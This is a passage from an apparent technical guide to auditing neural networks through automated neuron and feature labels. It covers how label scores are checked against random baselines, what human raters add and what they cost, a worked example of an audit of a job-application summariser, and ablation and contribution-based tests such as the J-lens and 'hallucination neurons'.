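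The test may be somewhat too strict because it counts any activation above zero. A label loses points even if the neuron responds only very weakly to an unrelated word. An auditor may not care about these responses, but a neuron's failure to respond to Thursdays is a more serious problem.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model used the neurons in the way the labels suggest. For a neuron labelled as representing years, they could give the model a prompt like "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its activation on a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect for the labels they tested. A simulation score can't reveal this problem because it only measures what activates a neuron.

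### Treating a label as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should mainly tell activating passages from non-activating ones. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is inactive nearly all the time, so predicting exactly how strongly it activates matters less than predicting whether it activates at all. They proposed five cheaper scores, including these two:

- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and several passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
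- **Fuzzing.** The passages have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Using both fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with a label. For example, a label can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it names the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature.

EleutherAI, the research group behind these scores, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Detection includes passages that don't activate the feature, so it can penalise the broad label if enough of those passages contain "stop". If they are chosen at random, few will, and the broad label will score almost as well as the correct one, as happened with "2001". The solution is to deliberately include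 near misses, such as "the bus stop", much as Huang and colleagues tested labels on sentences written to fit them.

### Similar scores for random networks

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the network learned the feature it describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

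The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were easier to tell apart in the smallest. The overlap didn't happen because fuzzing gives every feature a good score, since scores fell to nearly the level of guessing in a control experiment that replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

The examples suggest an explanation. One feature in an untrained network activated on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, and those are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random ones still activated on only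 one or a few tokens. The average label scores did not reflect this difference.

A high average score therefore isn't evidence that an audit has uncovered what a network learned. If a search finds a feature for a racial term, a random copy of the network might have a similar one, simply because the term is a frequent token. Labelling a random copy in the same way would provide a baseline, as it would for face neurons. But the experiment used autoencoder features, and the result might differ for individual neurons.

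In a related experiment, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but kept some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values while training the rest. These restricted autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Scores based on annotated data may do better here. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested scores that match features with annotated concepts in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The scores dropped sharply when untrained autoencoders or random activations replaced trained autoencoders. But like Network Dissection, they need a dataset with the concepts already annotated.

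### Checking that the score depends on the label

Fuzzing has another weakness, which Chen found in test items stored on Neuronpedia. The software that created them usually marked more tokens in non-activating passages (3.6 on average) than in activating ones (1.9). A rule that counts the marks and ignores the label could therefore get most answers right. Given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, such a rule has a balanced accuracy of 96.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the labels and 50 percent for guessing. On 500 further features, a rule without this information still scored higher than the language models, by 90.2 to 84.4 percent.

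The language models don't seem to have relied on counting. When Chen removed the difference in marks, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy hardly changed, so the published rankings of features may be fine. But a fuzzing accuracy of 84 percent means little by itself if a rule that ignores the label can reach 90 percent.

An auditor can check whether a score depends on the label by shuffling the labels, so that each feature gets another's, and scoring again. Chen did this for simulation scoring on passages without such cues. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct making the predictions, the average correlation was 0.19 with the right labels and 0.02 with shuffled ones. The model evidently used the labels, even though its predictions were poor.

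### Using several scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores instead of one:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do? |
| Responsiveness | Do natural texts that fit the label activate it more than those that don't? |
| Purity | Do the texts that activate it strongly all fit the label? |
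| Faithfulness | Does changing its activation make the model write more about the labelled concept? |

Comparing a label's clarity, responsiveness and purity scores can show why it is bad. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". The label's purity and responsiveness are high because the texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt", but its clarity is low because new sentences about belts don't activate the feature. A label that covers only one of several things a feature responds to has low purity instead.

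Puri and colleagues applied these scores to the labels that Choi and colleagues had written for Llama neurons. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10 percent by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. One likely reason is that Choi and colleagues had finetuned their labeller on labels with high simulation scores, so it learned to write similar ones. Puri and colleagues' own labels had much higher purity and responsiveness, and slightly lower clarity. But they had used FADE to improve their prompts, so their labels had a similar advantage on their own test.

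Purity can help an auditor find neurons with a second, unlabelled function. Before relying on a count of face neurons, the auditor could rescore the flagged neurons for purity and inspect those with low scores first.

But an individual score can change a lot from one run to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored autoencoder features in two language models with simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of purity. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the labeller and the wording of the label. For each change, they estimated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score.

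When they changed only the random draw, this share was at most 0.35 for all four scores, and about zero for simulation and purity. Detection was the most stable score overall, at 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models when they changed the labeller. Fuzzing was the least reliable, and even rewording a label could change its score considerably. Average scores were much steadier, so looking only at averages hides the problem.

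The ten best features in one draw, ranked by simulation, detection or purity, overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. An auditor who trusts only labels above some cutoff might therefore trust a different set if they repeated the scoring. Averaging over several draws should help, but it requires scoring each label several times.

An auditor could also keep several plausible labels for each neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to produce a set of candidate concepts with a statistical guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. If a neuron's set included both "animal" and "dog", a search for either word would find the neuron.

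## What human judgement adds and what it costs

Even a perfect label score can't reveal a pattern that the label leaves out but the auditor cares about. Hernandez and colleagues had to look at the photographs before they suspected that some face neurons in the blurred networks preferred female or Asian faces.

Someone also has to decide whether a feature is acceptable. Dreyer and colleagues see nothing wrong in principle with a network recognising people through specialised neurons, such as the one for dark-skinned people. They suspected a fairness problem because the network used that neuron to recognise steel drums. The neuron's label and label score would be the same however the network used it.

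People also have to decide which findings deserve more work. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* describes artificially pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in an open language model from Alibaba up and then down, and asking the model who it was. With one neuron pushed up, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated the replies for weirdness and coherence, but neither rating shows whether that neuron is dangerous or just odd.

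Researchers have hardly measured how well people make such judgements, though they have measured the narrower skill of predicting a neuron's activations after seeing its exemplars.

### Predicting which picture activates a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images strongly activate a neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and chose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

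The example images were either photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the neuron as much or as little as possible. Participants did better with photographs:

| Example images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% |
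| Only the single strongest, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without any examples, accuracy was close to guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Synthetic images can still help when the probing dataset lacks the feature, as with CLIP's Star Wars neuron, but otherwise an auditor should probably start with photographs. It also seems worth showing inspectors the images that activate a neuron least, which MILAN's exemplar sets leave out. Accuracy tended to rise when participants saw them, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions.

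Experts did no better than lay people, which suggests that an auditor could hire online workers for this kind of task, although a study of 23 people could easily miss a modest difference. But participants only had to pick a picture, not say what the neuron detects. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they don't know how the participants did it. An accuracy of 92 percent therefore doesn't mean that people could have correctly labelled 92 percent of the neurons.

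The experiment also used photographs from the extremes of each neuron's range, which made the task as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and then made the task harder. They hired more than 1,900 online workers to test 84 randomly chosen neurons from each of nine image models. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80 percent for all the models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, even though some were much larger or had been trained on 400 times as many images.

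For two of the models, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, such as those at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even though the examples stayed the same, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. Neurons that had been easy to predict in the original task were not reliably easy in this one.

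One possible reason is that many features are rare. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1 percent of the photographs. If a neuron detects herons, a photograph at the 99th percentile will usually show something else, and knowing that the neuron detects herons won't help much. Oikarinen and Weng saw something similar with CLIP-Dissect's labels, which fitted the top 0.1 percent of images quite well. Images sampled from the top 1 or 5 percent often showed things only loosely related to the label, though labels for colours and other simple features fitted these wider samples better.

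Adding a few examples of moderate activation to each exemplar set would give inspectors a better idea of what the neuron does on ordinary inputs.

Auditors often want to know how changing an image would affect a neuron's activation, such as whether removing a plaster would lower it when every exemplar contains one. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested how well people predict such effects by asking them which of two altered images activates a neuron more. Zimmermann and colleagues reported that synthetic images helped in this task too, but no more than photographs did.

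### How people rate labels

People can also judge a label directly. Oikarinen and Weng showed online workers a CLIP-Dissect label with the ten images that most activated the neuron, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label matched the images. Three workers rated each label, and the study covered up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks. The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree".

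To check the raters, the researchers gave 10 neurons in each layer a random word as a label. These labels should have scored close to 1, but they averaged 2.61, so less than one point separates CLIP-Dissect's labels from random words. Some workers may have been careless, and others may have tried to find a connection where there was none. An average rating means little without this baseline, so auditors who hire raters should include some random labels.

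Careful raters disagree too. In the smaller study, two evaluators judged whether labels matched and gave the same answer ("yes", "maybe" or "no") for only 68.4 percent of the neurons. Most disagreements involved a "maybe"; one evaluator said "yes" and the other "no" in only 2.4 percent of cases. Whether an audit counts a "maybe" as a match could therefore change its results more than the choice of evaluator, so it would be best to report the "maybe" answers separately.

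### Making ratings affordable

Inspecting every neuron in Qwen3-8B would take about 7,400 hours at one minute each. That rate is optimistic, since the expert who wrote labels for Choi and colleagues needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would bring the total to more than 26,000 hours. Image networks are smaller, but Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their prediction task on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

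Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found a way to make human ratings much cheaper. Workers saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the labelled concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations. They chose this method because asking workers whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly favours broad labels.

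Doing this for all 50,000 images in the probing dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600 for a single label. Rating a random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are too rare for that. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has about a 9 percent chance of including even one.

The first saving comes from choosing more informative images. The correlation is an average over all images,

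ρ = Σ p(x) a(x) c(x),

where p(x) is 1/50,000, and a and c are the activations and concept ratings, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images for which the product a(x)c(x) is far from zero have the most influence on the result, so those are the ones worth paying people to rate.

Nobody knows c(x) before the rating, but SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, can provide a guess, ĉ(x). Oikarinen and colleagues picked images with a probability q(x) roughly proportional to |a(x)ĉ(x)|, then corrected for the uneven selection:

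ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] a(x) c(x),

where the sum now covers only the n selected images. An image that was 100 times as likely to be selected as in a random sample gets one hundredth of the weight. If SigLIP guesses badly, the estimate becomes noisier, but it isn't pushed in a particular direction, because every image keeps some chance of selection. This method, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

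The second saving comes from combining the ratings better. Workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that error rate, one worker rating all 50,000 images would select about 43 of the 50 lizards and wrongly select about 6,500 other images.

Bayes' rule takes this into account by starting from a prior, π, which is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image. If k of m workers say "yes" and each has an error rate of η, the probability becomes

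P(present) = π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) / [π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) + (1 − π)η^k (1 − η)^(m−k)].

With two workers and an error rate of 13 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Ratings | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 4% | 31% | 98% |
| One "yes", one "no" | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| Both "no" | Almost 0% | 0.02% | 2% |

If both workers said "yes", a majority vote would treat the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives it a high probability only if it was reasonably likely before they rated the image. The researchers again used SigLIP to set the prior probability for each image, which gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

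Together, the two savings make the study about 150 times cheaper. Rating a label with 90 images and two workers per image cost 72 cents, so 1,000 labels cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for equally accurate results without these methods. The estimated correlations should still be off by about 12 percent on average.

A drawback of the SigLIP prior is that it lets a model's output count alongside the raters' answers. The lowest prior the method allows is 0.1 percent, and with this prior the concept remains very unlikely even after two people have said it is present. That would be a problem in an audit for something SigLIP doesn't recognise, such as an unusual sign of skin disease. Oikarinen and colleagues also report results with a fixed prior of 1 percent for every image, which removes SigLIP from this step. An auditor looking for unusual features should use a similar prior and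 more than two raters. For a medical network, the raters would also need medical knowledge, and they would cost more than 0.4 cents an image.

### How much to automate

Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as "operating without human input", which is true of labelling the neurons, but people wrote the lists of features for the ox audit and inspected the neurons that fitted neither list. Hernandez and colleagues sound much more cautious when they call MILAN's labels partial and potentially noisy, but the two groups divided the work between programs and people in much the same way.

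People also have a role in methods that aim for as little human involvement as possible. For example, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, labelled the neurons of BERT, an older language model, with topics that other language models had found in Amazon reviews. They named the groups of similar topics by hand, choosing "Color", for instance, for a group that included "pink color" and "hue". Those names determine what an auditor can later search for. In an evaluation that involved human annotators, on average 75 percent of a neuron's top two labels were right, but those two labels covered only half of the labels it should have had.

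Some practitioners doubt that full automation would work. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four researchers with experience debugging networks. One thought that a tool could check simple things like the dimensions of the data, but that "deeper issues require human intervention". Another worried that the more a single tool does, the more assumptions it has to make, and the sooner one of them fails. Four interviews about debugging in general are weak evidence, but the second concern does apply to neuron audits, since an error in a label carries over into every later step.

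The most ambitious automation is an agent that does an inspector's work. MAIA, from 2024, gives a language model tools for viewing the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generating new images and editing existing ones. The agent forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it before labelling the neuron. In principle, it could remove the plaster from a picture and measure how the activation changes, which a person can't do by looking at exemplars.

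When Oikarinen and colleagues had people rate MAIA's labels, their average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.19 for the best method, Linear Explanations, which here chose a single concept from a fixed list. The researchers suggest that MAIA, like other methods that use language models, focuses too much on the strongest activations and produces labels of uneven quality. In the first run, MAIA produced no label for about 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in the other. The researchers used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an agent based on a current model might do considerably better.

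MAIA cost about 65 cents per neuron in one network and $1.16 in the other, roughly as much as paying people to check the resulting label. The following table shows what different kinds of work would cost for a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-8B, if the price per neuron stayed the same:

| Work | Cost per neuron | Cost for 442,368 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic label (Choi and colleagues) | $0.046 | $20,000 |
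| Three human descriptions (MILAN) | $0.24 | $106,000 |
| Human check of one label (Oikarinen and colleagues) | $0.72 | $319,000 |
| Label from an agent (MAIA) | $0.65 to $1.16 | $288,000 to $513,000 |
| Human prediction task (Zimmermann and colleagues) | About $3.60 | $1.6 million |

The first price is for a language model and the others are for image networks. People would probably take longer to read passages than to look at pictures.

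*AnyBottle* (2026) sensibly concludes from MAIA's price that the agent is impractical for thousands of features but affordable once a cheaper method has reduced them to a handful. An auditor could likewise run an agent on the flagged neurons, before or alongside human inspection.

Newer agents also do some of the searching. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a supervising agent passes requests to two others. One looks for features that respond differently to different groups of prompts, and the other explains individual features. A user can ask for "safety-relevant features" instead of writing a list of search words, but the agent then decides what is relevant to safety, a judgement that an auditor should make or at least check.

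Automatic pipelines can also hide uncertainty that a person would report. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a model to describe each feature from at most five examples, then tests the description on further examples. The model is instructed to "be specific" and not to hedge, whereas a person who saw no clear pattern in five examples could say so.

### How often model judges agree with people

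*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies features instead of neurons. These features are patterns in the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. One of the researchers labelled each feature shown in the paper's figures as coherent, ambiguous or "token form". The last label is for features that reflect something like spelling or capital letters rather than meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then sorted the same features three times, seeing only the top 20 tokens for each.

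The model's majority verdict matched the researcher's in 81.8 percent of 99 cases. Most features were coherent, so even a judge that called every feature coherent would have matched the researcher in 59 to 75 percent of cases, judging by the published counts. When the model disagreed with the researcher, it usually called the feature coherent, so an auditor who relied on it would probably accept some muddled features.

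All three of the model's runs agreed on 93.4 percent of the features, which is higher than the model's rate of agreement with the researcher. Running the same judge several times reduces random errors but can't reveal a bias that all the runs share.

The researcher also judged whether each feature supported the paper's interpretation of the example it appeared in. Of the 99 cases, 85 were readable but only 66 supported the interpretation. In one example, a model is about to write "guilty" after text saying that a jury has reviewed the evidence. A feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raises the score for "guilty". This feature is easy to label, but it does little to explain why the model predicts a guilty verdict. The researcher and his colleagues based their interpretations only on features that passed both checks.

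Model judges can also help compare labelling methods. Oikarinen and colleagues ranked five methods with SigLIP and then with human ratings. They concluded that the order was stable, but this is true for only one of their two networks. In the other, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second when the researchers used the fixed prior, which does not use SigLIP to interpret the ratings. The differences between the middle methods were small, so the change may be due to chance. Linear Explanations came first in every comparison.

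None of these studies measured how often a model and a person agree that a neuron is a problem for a particular use. Until a study does, a model judge is better suited to selecting neurons for people to inspect than to clearing neurons that nobody will inspect.

### Dividing the work

Here is an invented example of how to use people where their judgement matters most. A company wants to use Qwen3-8B to summarise job applications, and an auditor is looking for neurons that respond to an applicant's ethnicity, religion or disability.

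1. A program labels and scores all 442,368 neurons, at a cost of about $20,000.
2. The auditor searches the labels for a list of terms written in advance. This flags 1,200 neurons. Because the stakes are high, people will inspect all of them, including those whose labels have low scores.
3. A model judge looks through the exemplars of the other neurons and picks out 9,168 doubtful ones, which might respond to one of these features although their labels don't mention it.
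4. The auditor draws random samples of 600 doubtful neurons and 2,400 of the rest.
5. Two people inspect all 4,200 neurons in random order, without knowing which group each one comes from.

At a minute per neuron, this takes 140 hours of work, about 2 percent of the time needed for one person to inspect everything. The results are as follows:

| Group | Neurons | Inspected | Confirmed | Estimated total |
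|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 | 780 | 780 |
| Doubtful | 9,168 | 600 | 30 | 458 |
| Rest | 432,000 | 2,400 | 1 | 180 |

The estimated total for each group is the number of confirmed neurons scaled up to the group's size, as in the face-neuron example. The three estimates add up to 1,418 neurons, of which the search found 780, or 55 percent.

The auditor can now decide what to do about the missing 45 percent. The labels of the 30 confirmed neurons in the doubtful group may suggest words the search should have included. Inspecting the rest of that group would take about 290 more hours and should raise the share found to about 87 percent. That is probably worth the time for a tool that affects people's jobs.

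The estimate for the last group is very uncertain because it depends on a single confirmed neuron. The true number could plausibly be from 5 to 1,000. Even if the sample had contained no confirmed neurons, the group could still have had several hundred. Inspecting more of the group would narrow this range, but slowly.

Mistakes by the model judge don't bias these estimates. If it misses many neurons that respond to religion, they end up in the last group, where the random sample tends to include more of them. A poor judge does make the estimates less precise and the search for missed neurons less efficient.

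Mistakes by the inspectors are more serious. Each neuron they wrongly confirm in the last group adds 180 to the estimate, so wrongly confirming only 1 in 200 of the neurons they inspect there would add about 2,000 neurons that don't exist. The auditor should therefore have several more people check every confirmed neuron from that group, which takes little time because there are so few.

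## Testing whether a labelled neuron affects behaviour

In the invented audit of job applications, inspectors confirmed 780 of the flagged neurons, but the auditor still doesn't know whether any of them affects the model's summaries. A neuron might respond to religion because the model has to copy the word "mosque", or because the model writes less warmly about Muslim applicants. To find out, the auditor has to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes, or estimate that effect.

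### Ablation, amplification and relevance scores

Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. The result of an ablation means little without a comparison, because removing almost any neurons disturbs a network slightly. A good control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and repeat this several times. The auditor should also test the network on unrelated tasks, because a model that mentions religion less often after an ablation may be writing worse in general.

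A lack of effect is harder to interpret. If either of two neurons can produce an output on its own, removing one changes nothing, but removing both stops the output. Language models seem to have a lot of this redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An auditor should therefore ablate flagged neurons in groups as well as individually.

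Amplification increases a neuron's activation. One method multiplies the activation by a factor α, which has no effect on inputs where the neuron is inactive. Another adds the neuron's output vector to the model's internal state, whether or not the input activates the neuron. *Neuron Persona Library* used the second method on Qwen3-8B, adding one neuron's output vector at a time and asking the model who it was. About 4 percent of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as someone or something other than an AI.

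The first push for each neuron added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical internal state at that layer, while a single neuron normally contributes a tiny fraction of that state. The project reduced the strength only if the reply was incoherent. The replies therefore show what a neuron's output vector can do to the model, which may be very different from what the neuron does in ordinary use. The project compares each reply with the model's normal answer. A stricter control would add a random vector of the same length, to see how often any large push produces a strange persona.

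Relevance scores, like those in SemanticLens, estimate each neuron's influence without changing anything. A simple version multiplies the neuron's activation a by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output y changes as the activation changes:

effect of removing the neuron ≈ −a × ∂y/∂a.

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every neuron, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each neuron or group. But the estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the neuron's activation falls to zero. In the example with two redundant neurons, both gradients are zero, so both neurons would seem irrelevant. A natural check is to change the highest-scoring neurons and see whether the output changes. Arora and colleagues did this when they used gradient-based scores to find about 100 neurons that control a language model's answers in a grammar task.

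All three methods can find effects that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. An auditor who ablated the 780 neurons one at a time and accepted every result significant at the 5 percent level would expect about 39 false alarms even if none of the neurons mattered.

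Méloux and colleagues warn that relevance scores, and even experiments that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights is therefore a useful check, as it is for label scores.

### Deleting the text neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives a good example of an ablation guided by labels. It uses the classifier trained on captioned photographs, which did worse when the test images were captioned with random, usually wrong, names. The classifier has 300 text neurons, which are those whose MILAN labels contain "text", "word" or "letter".

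Hernandez and colleagues then deleted text neurons in three steps:

1. They removed each text neuron on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out images from the training collection, where any writing was correct.
2. They sorted the neurons by this drop, with the least important first.
3. They deleted the neurons one after another in that order, and tested the network on the images with random names after each deletion.

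Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. As a control, the researchers sorted all the neurons in the same way, ignoring the labels, and deleted neurons from that list. Accuracy then rose by less than 1 point, so using the labels improved accuracy more than sorting alone.

The test set had 1,000 images, so the 4.9-point gain is 49 more correct answers, while the control gained fewer than 10. That difference is probably too large to be chance, but the result comes from a single trained network.

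The 4.9-point gain is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best stopping point using accuracy on the misleading images themselves, which they argue an auditor would not normally have. When they instead stopped at the last point before accuracy on the ordinary held-out images fell permanently, they deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. The misleading names had lowered the network's accuracy by 11.1 points, so this more realistic method recovered 28 percent of the loss, compared with 44 percent in the best case.

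Once the labels suggest that a network reads captions, an auditor could probably do better by writing wrong names on some held-out images. The auditor could use half of those images to choose the stopping point and the other half to measure the result.

The order of deletion may also have limited the gain. Half of the held-out images had a correct caption, so a neuron that helped the network use captions also helped its accuracy. Removing such a neuron would have appeared to lower accuracy, which would have put it near the end of the list. If so, the procedure started with the text neurons that mattered least for the problem. Sorting the neurons by their effect on images with wrong captions would avoid this.

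The experiment doesn't show that all 300 text neurons affect the network's answers, or that deleting neurons is a good repair. The network still relied on captions afterwards, much as the melanoma classifier still relied on artefacts after pruning.

### Which descriptions go with important neurons

Hernandez and colleagues also used ablation to test which kinds of neuron matter most in a ResNet18 trained on ordinary ImageNet. They labelled its neurons with MILAN and ranked them in seven ways. Four rankings were based on the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions in the label, and the other three on the label's length, its grammatical complexity, and the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words. For each ranking, they deleted neurons 2 percent at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured accuracy after each step. For comparison, they also deleted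 neurons in random order five times.

Deleting neurons whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random neurons. Deleting neurons whose labels had very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than random deletion did.

A network may appear to depend more on neurons for properties like colour and shape than on neurons for odd mixtures of objects because of the layers they are in. The researchers report that neurons with adjectives in their labels are most common in early layers, and those with dissimilar words in late ones. Everything in a network depends on its early layers, which are also small. The first layer of a ResNet18 has 64 neurons, while the last group of layers has 512 in this count. Each deletion step removes about 20 neurons, which could be almost a third of the first layer but only 4 percent of the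 last group. The random deletions were spread over the whole network, so they don't correct for this. Separating the effect of the description from that of the layer would require comparing each deleted neuron with a random one from the same layer.

The researchers suspected that neurons with dissimilar words in their labels make the network easier to fool. One such neuron, labelled with both animals and vehicles, strongly influences the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as "amphibian". They interpreted this as confusion between vehicles and animals, but ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, so the answer was a fairly sensible label for the pasted object. Ignoring the rest of the photograph is still a mistake, but this example is poor evidence that the neuron's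 mixed role caused it.

### What activates a neuron and what it contributes

Ablation shows that a neuron has an effect, but doesn't describe that effect. For language models, output-based labels can describe what the neuron contributes.

This is possible because a neuron's contribution has a simple form. Whatever the input, the neuron adds the same vector w to the model's internal state x, multiplied by its activation:

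x ← x + a(x) w.

The input determines a(x), which can be positive, negative or close to zero, but not the direction of w. An activation label describes the inputs for which a(x) is far from zero. A contribution label describes how adding or subtracting w changes which words the model is likely to produce.

Shone and Dunlap found a Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author. Its inputs look like an odd mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

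The automatic description by Choi and colleagues probably leaves out "John" because the neuron helps to predict the next word. The neuron therefore activates most on the tokens before "John", and those are the tokens highlighted for the labeller.

The sign of the activation matters too. When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding w lowers the score of "John" by 0.8 and that the activation is −3. The neuron then raises the score by 2.4. An auditor who looked only at w would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

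Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a vector contributes. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how a small change in each number at one layer would change each number at a later one. The J-lens averages these matrices over many positions in many texts to produce a single mapping from a vector at a given layer to the words it tends to promote. This accounts for what the later layers do to the vector, unlike multiplying w by the model's output matrix.

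Contribution labels can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions give very noisy gradients, which corrupt the J-lens average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Even a perfect average could miss what a neuron does in one rare context. The auditor can check a contribution label by ablating the neuron on relevant prompts. Ablating a neuron labelled "John" should lower the probability of "John" more than ablating other equally active neurons in the same layer does.

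In the audit of job applications, an auditor could search the activation labels for "religion" to find neurons that respond to an applicant's faith, and the contribution labels for words like "unreliable" to find neurons that make the summary harsher. Neurons that appear in both searches deserve the most attention. Shone and Dunlap used both criteria to choose neurons for their safety experiments, and amplifying these neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

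### The dispute over hallucination neurons

Researchers can also label neurons statistically, without describing their inputs or contributions. They record a model's activations during good and bad behaviour, then select the neurons that best predict which behaviour occurs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *H-Neurons* to look for neurons behind hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model.

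The researchers asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, so that lucky guesses would not affect the comparison. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. For those words, the researchers measured each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it added, divided by the length of its layer's whole output.

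They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. It gives each neuron j a weight θ_j, and its training minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|.

The second term, called an L1 penalty, makes most of the weights exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "hallucination neurons". They made up less than 0.1 percent of the neurons in each of six models. Llama-3.1-8B had about ten of them.

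On new TriviaQA questions, the classifiers correctly classified 70 to 84 percent of answers, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama-3.3-70B reached 96.7 percent, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B reached only 43.1 percent, which was worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

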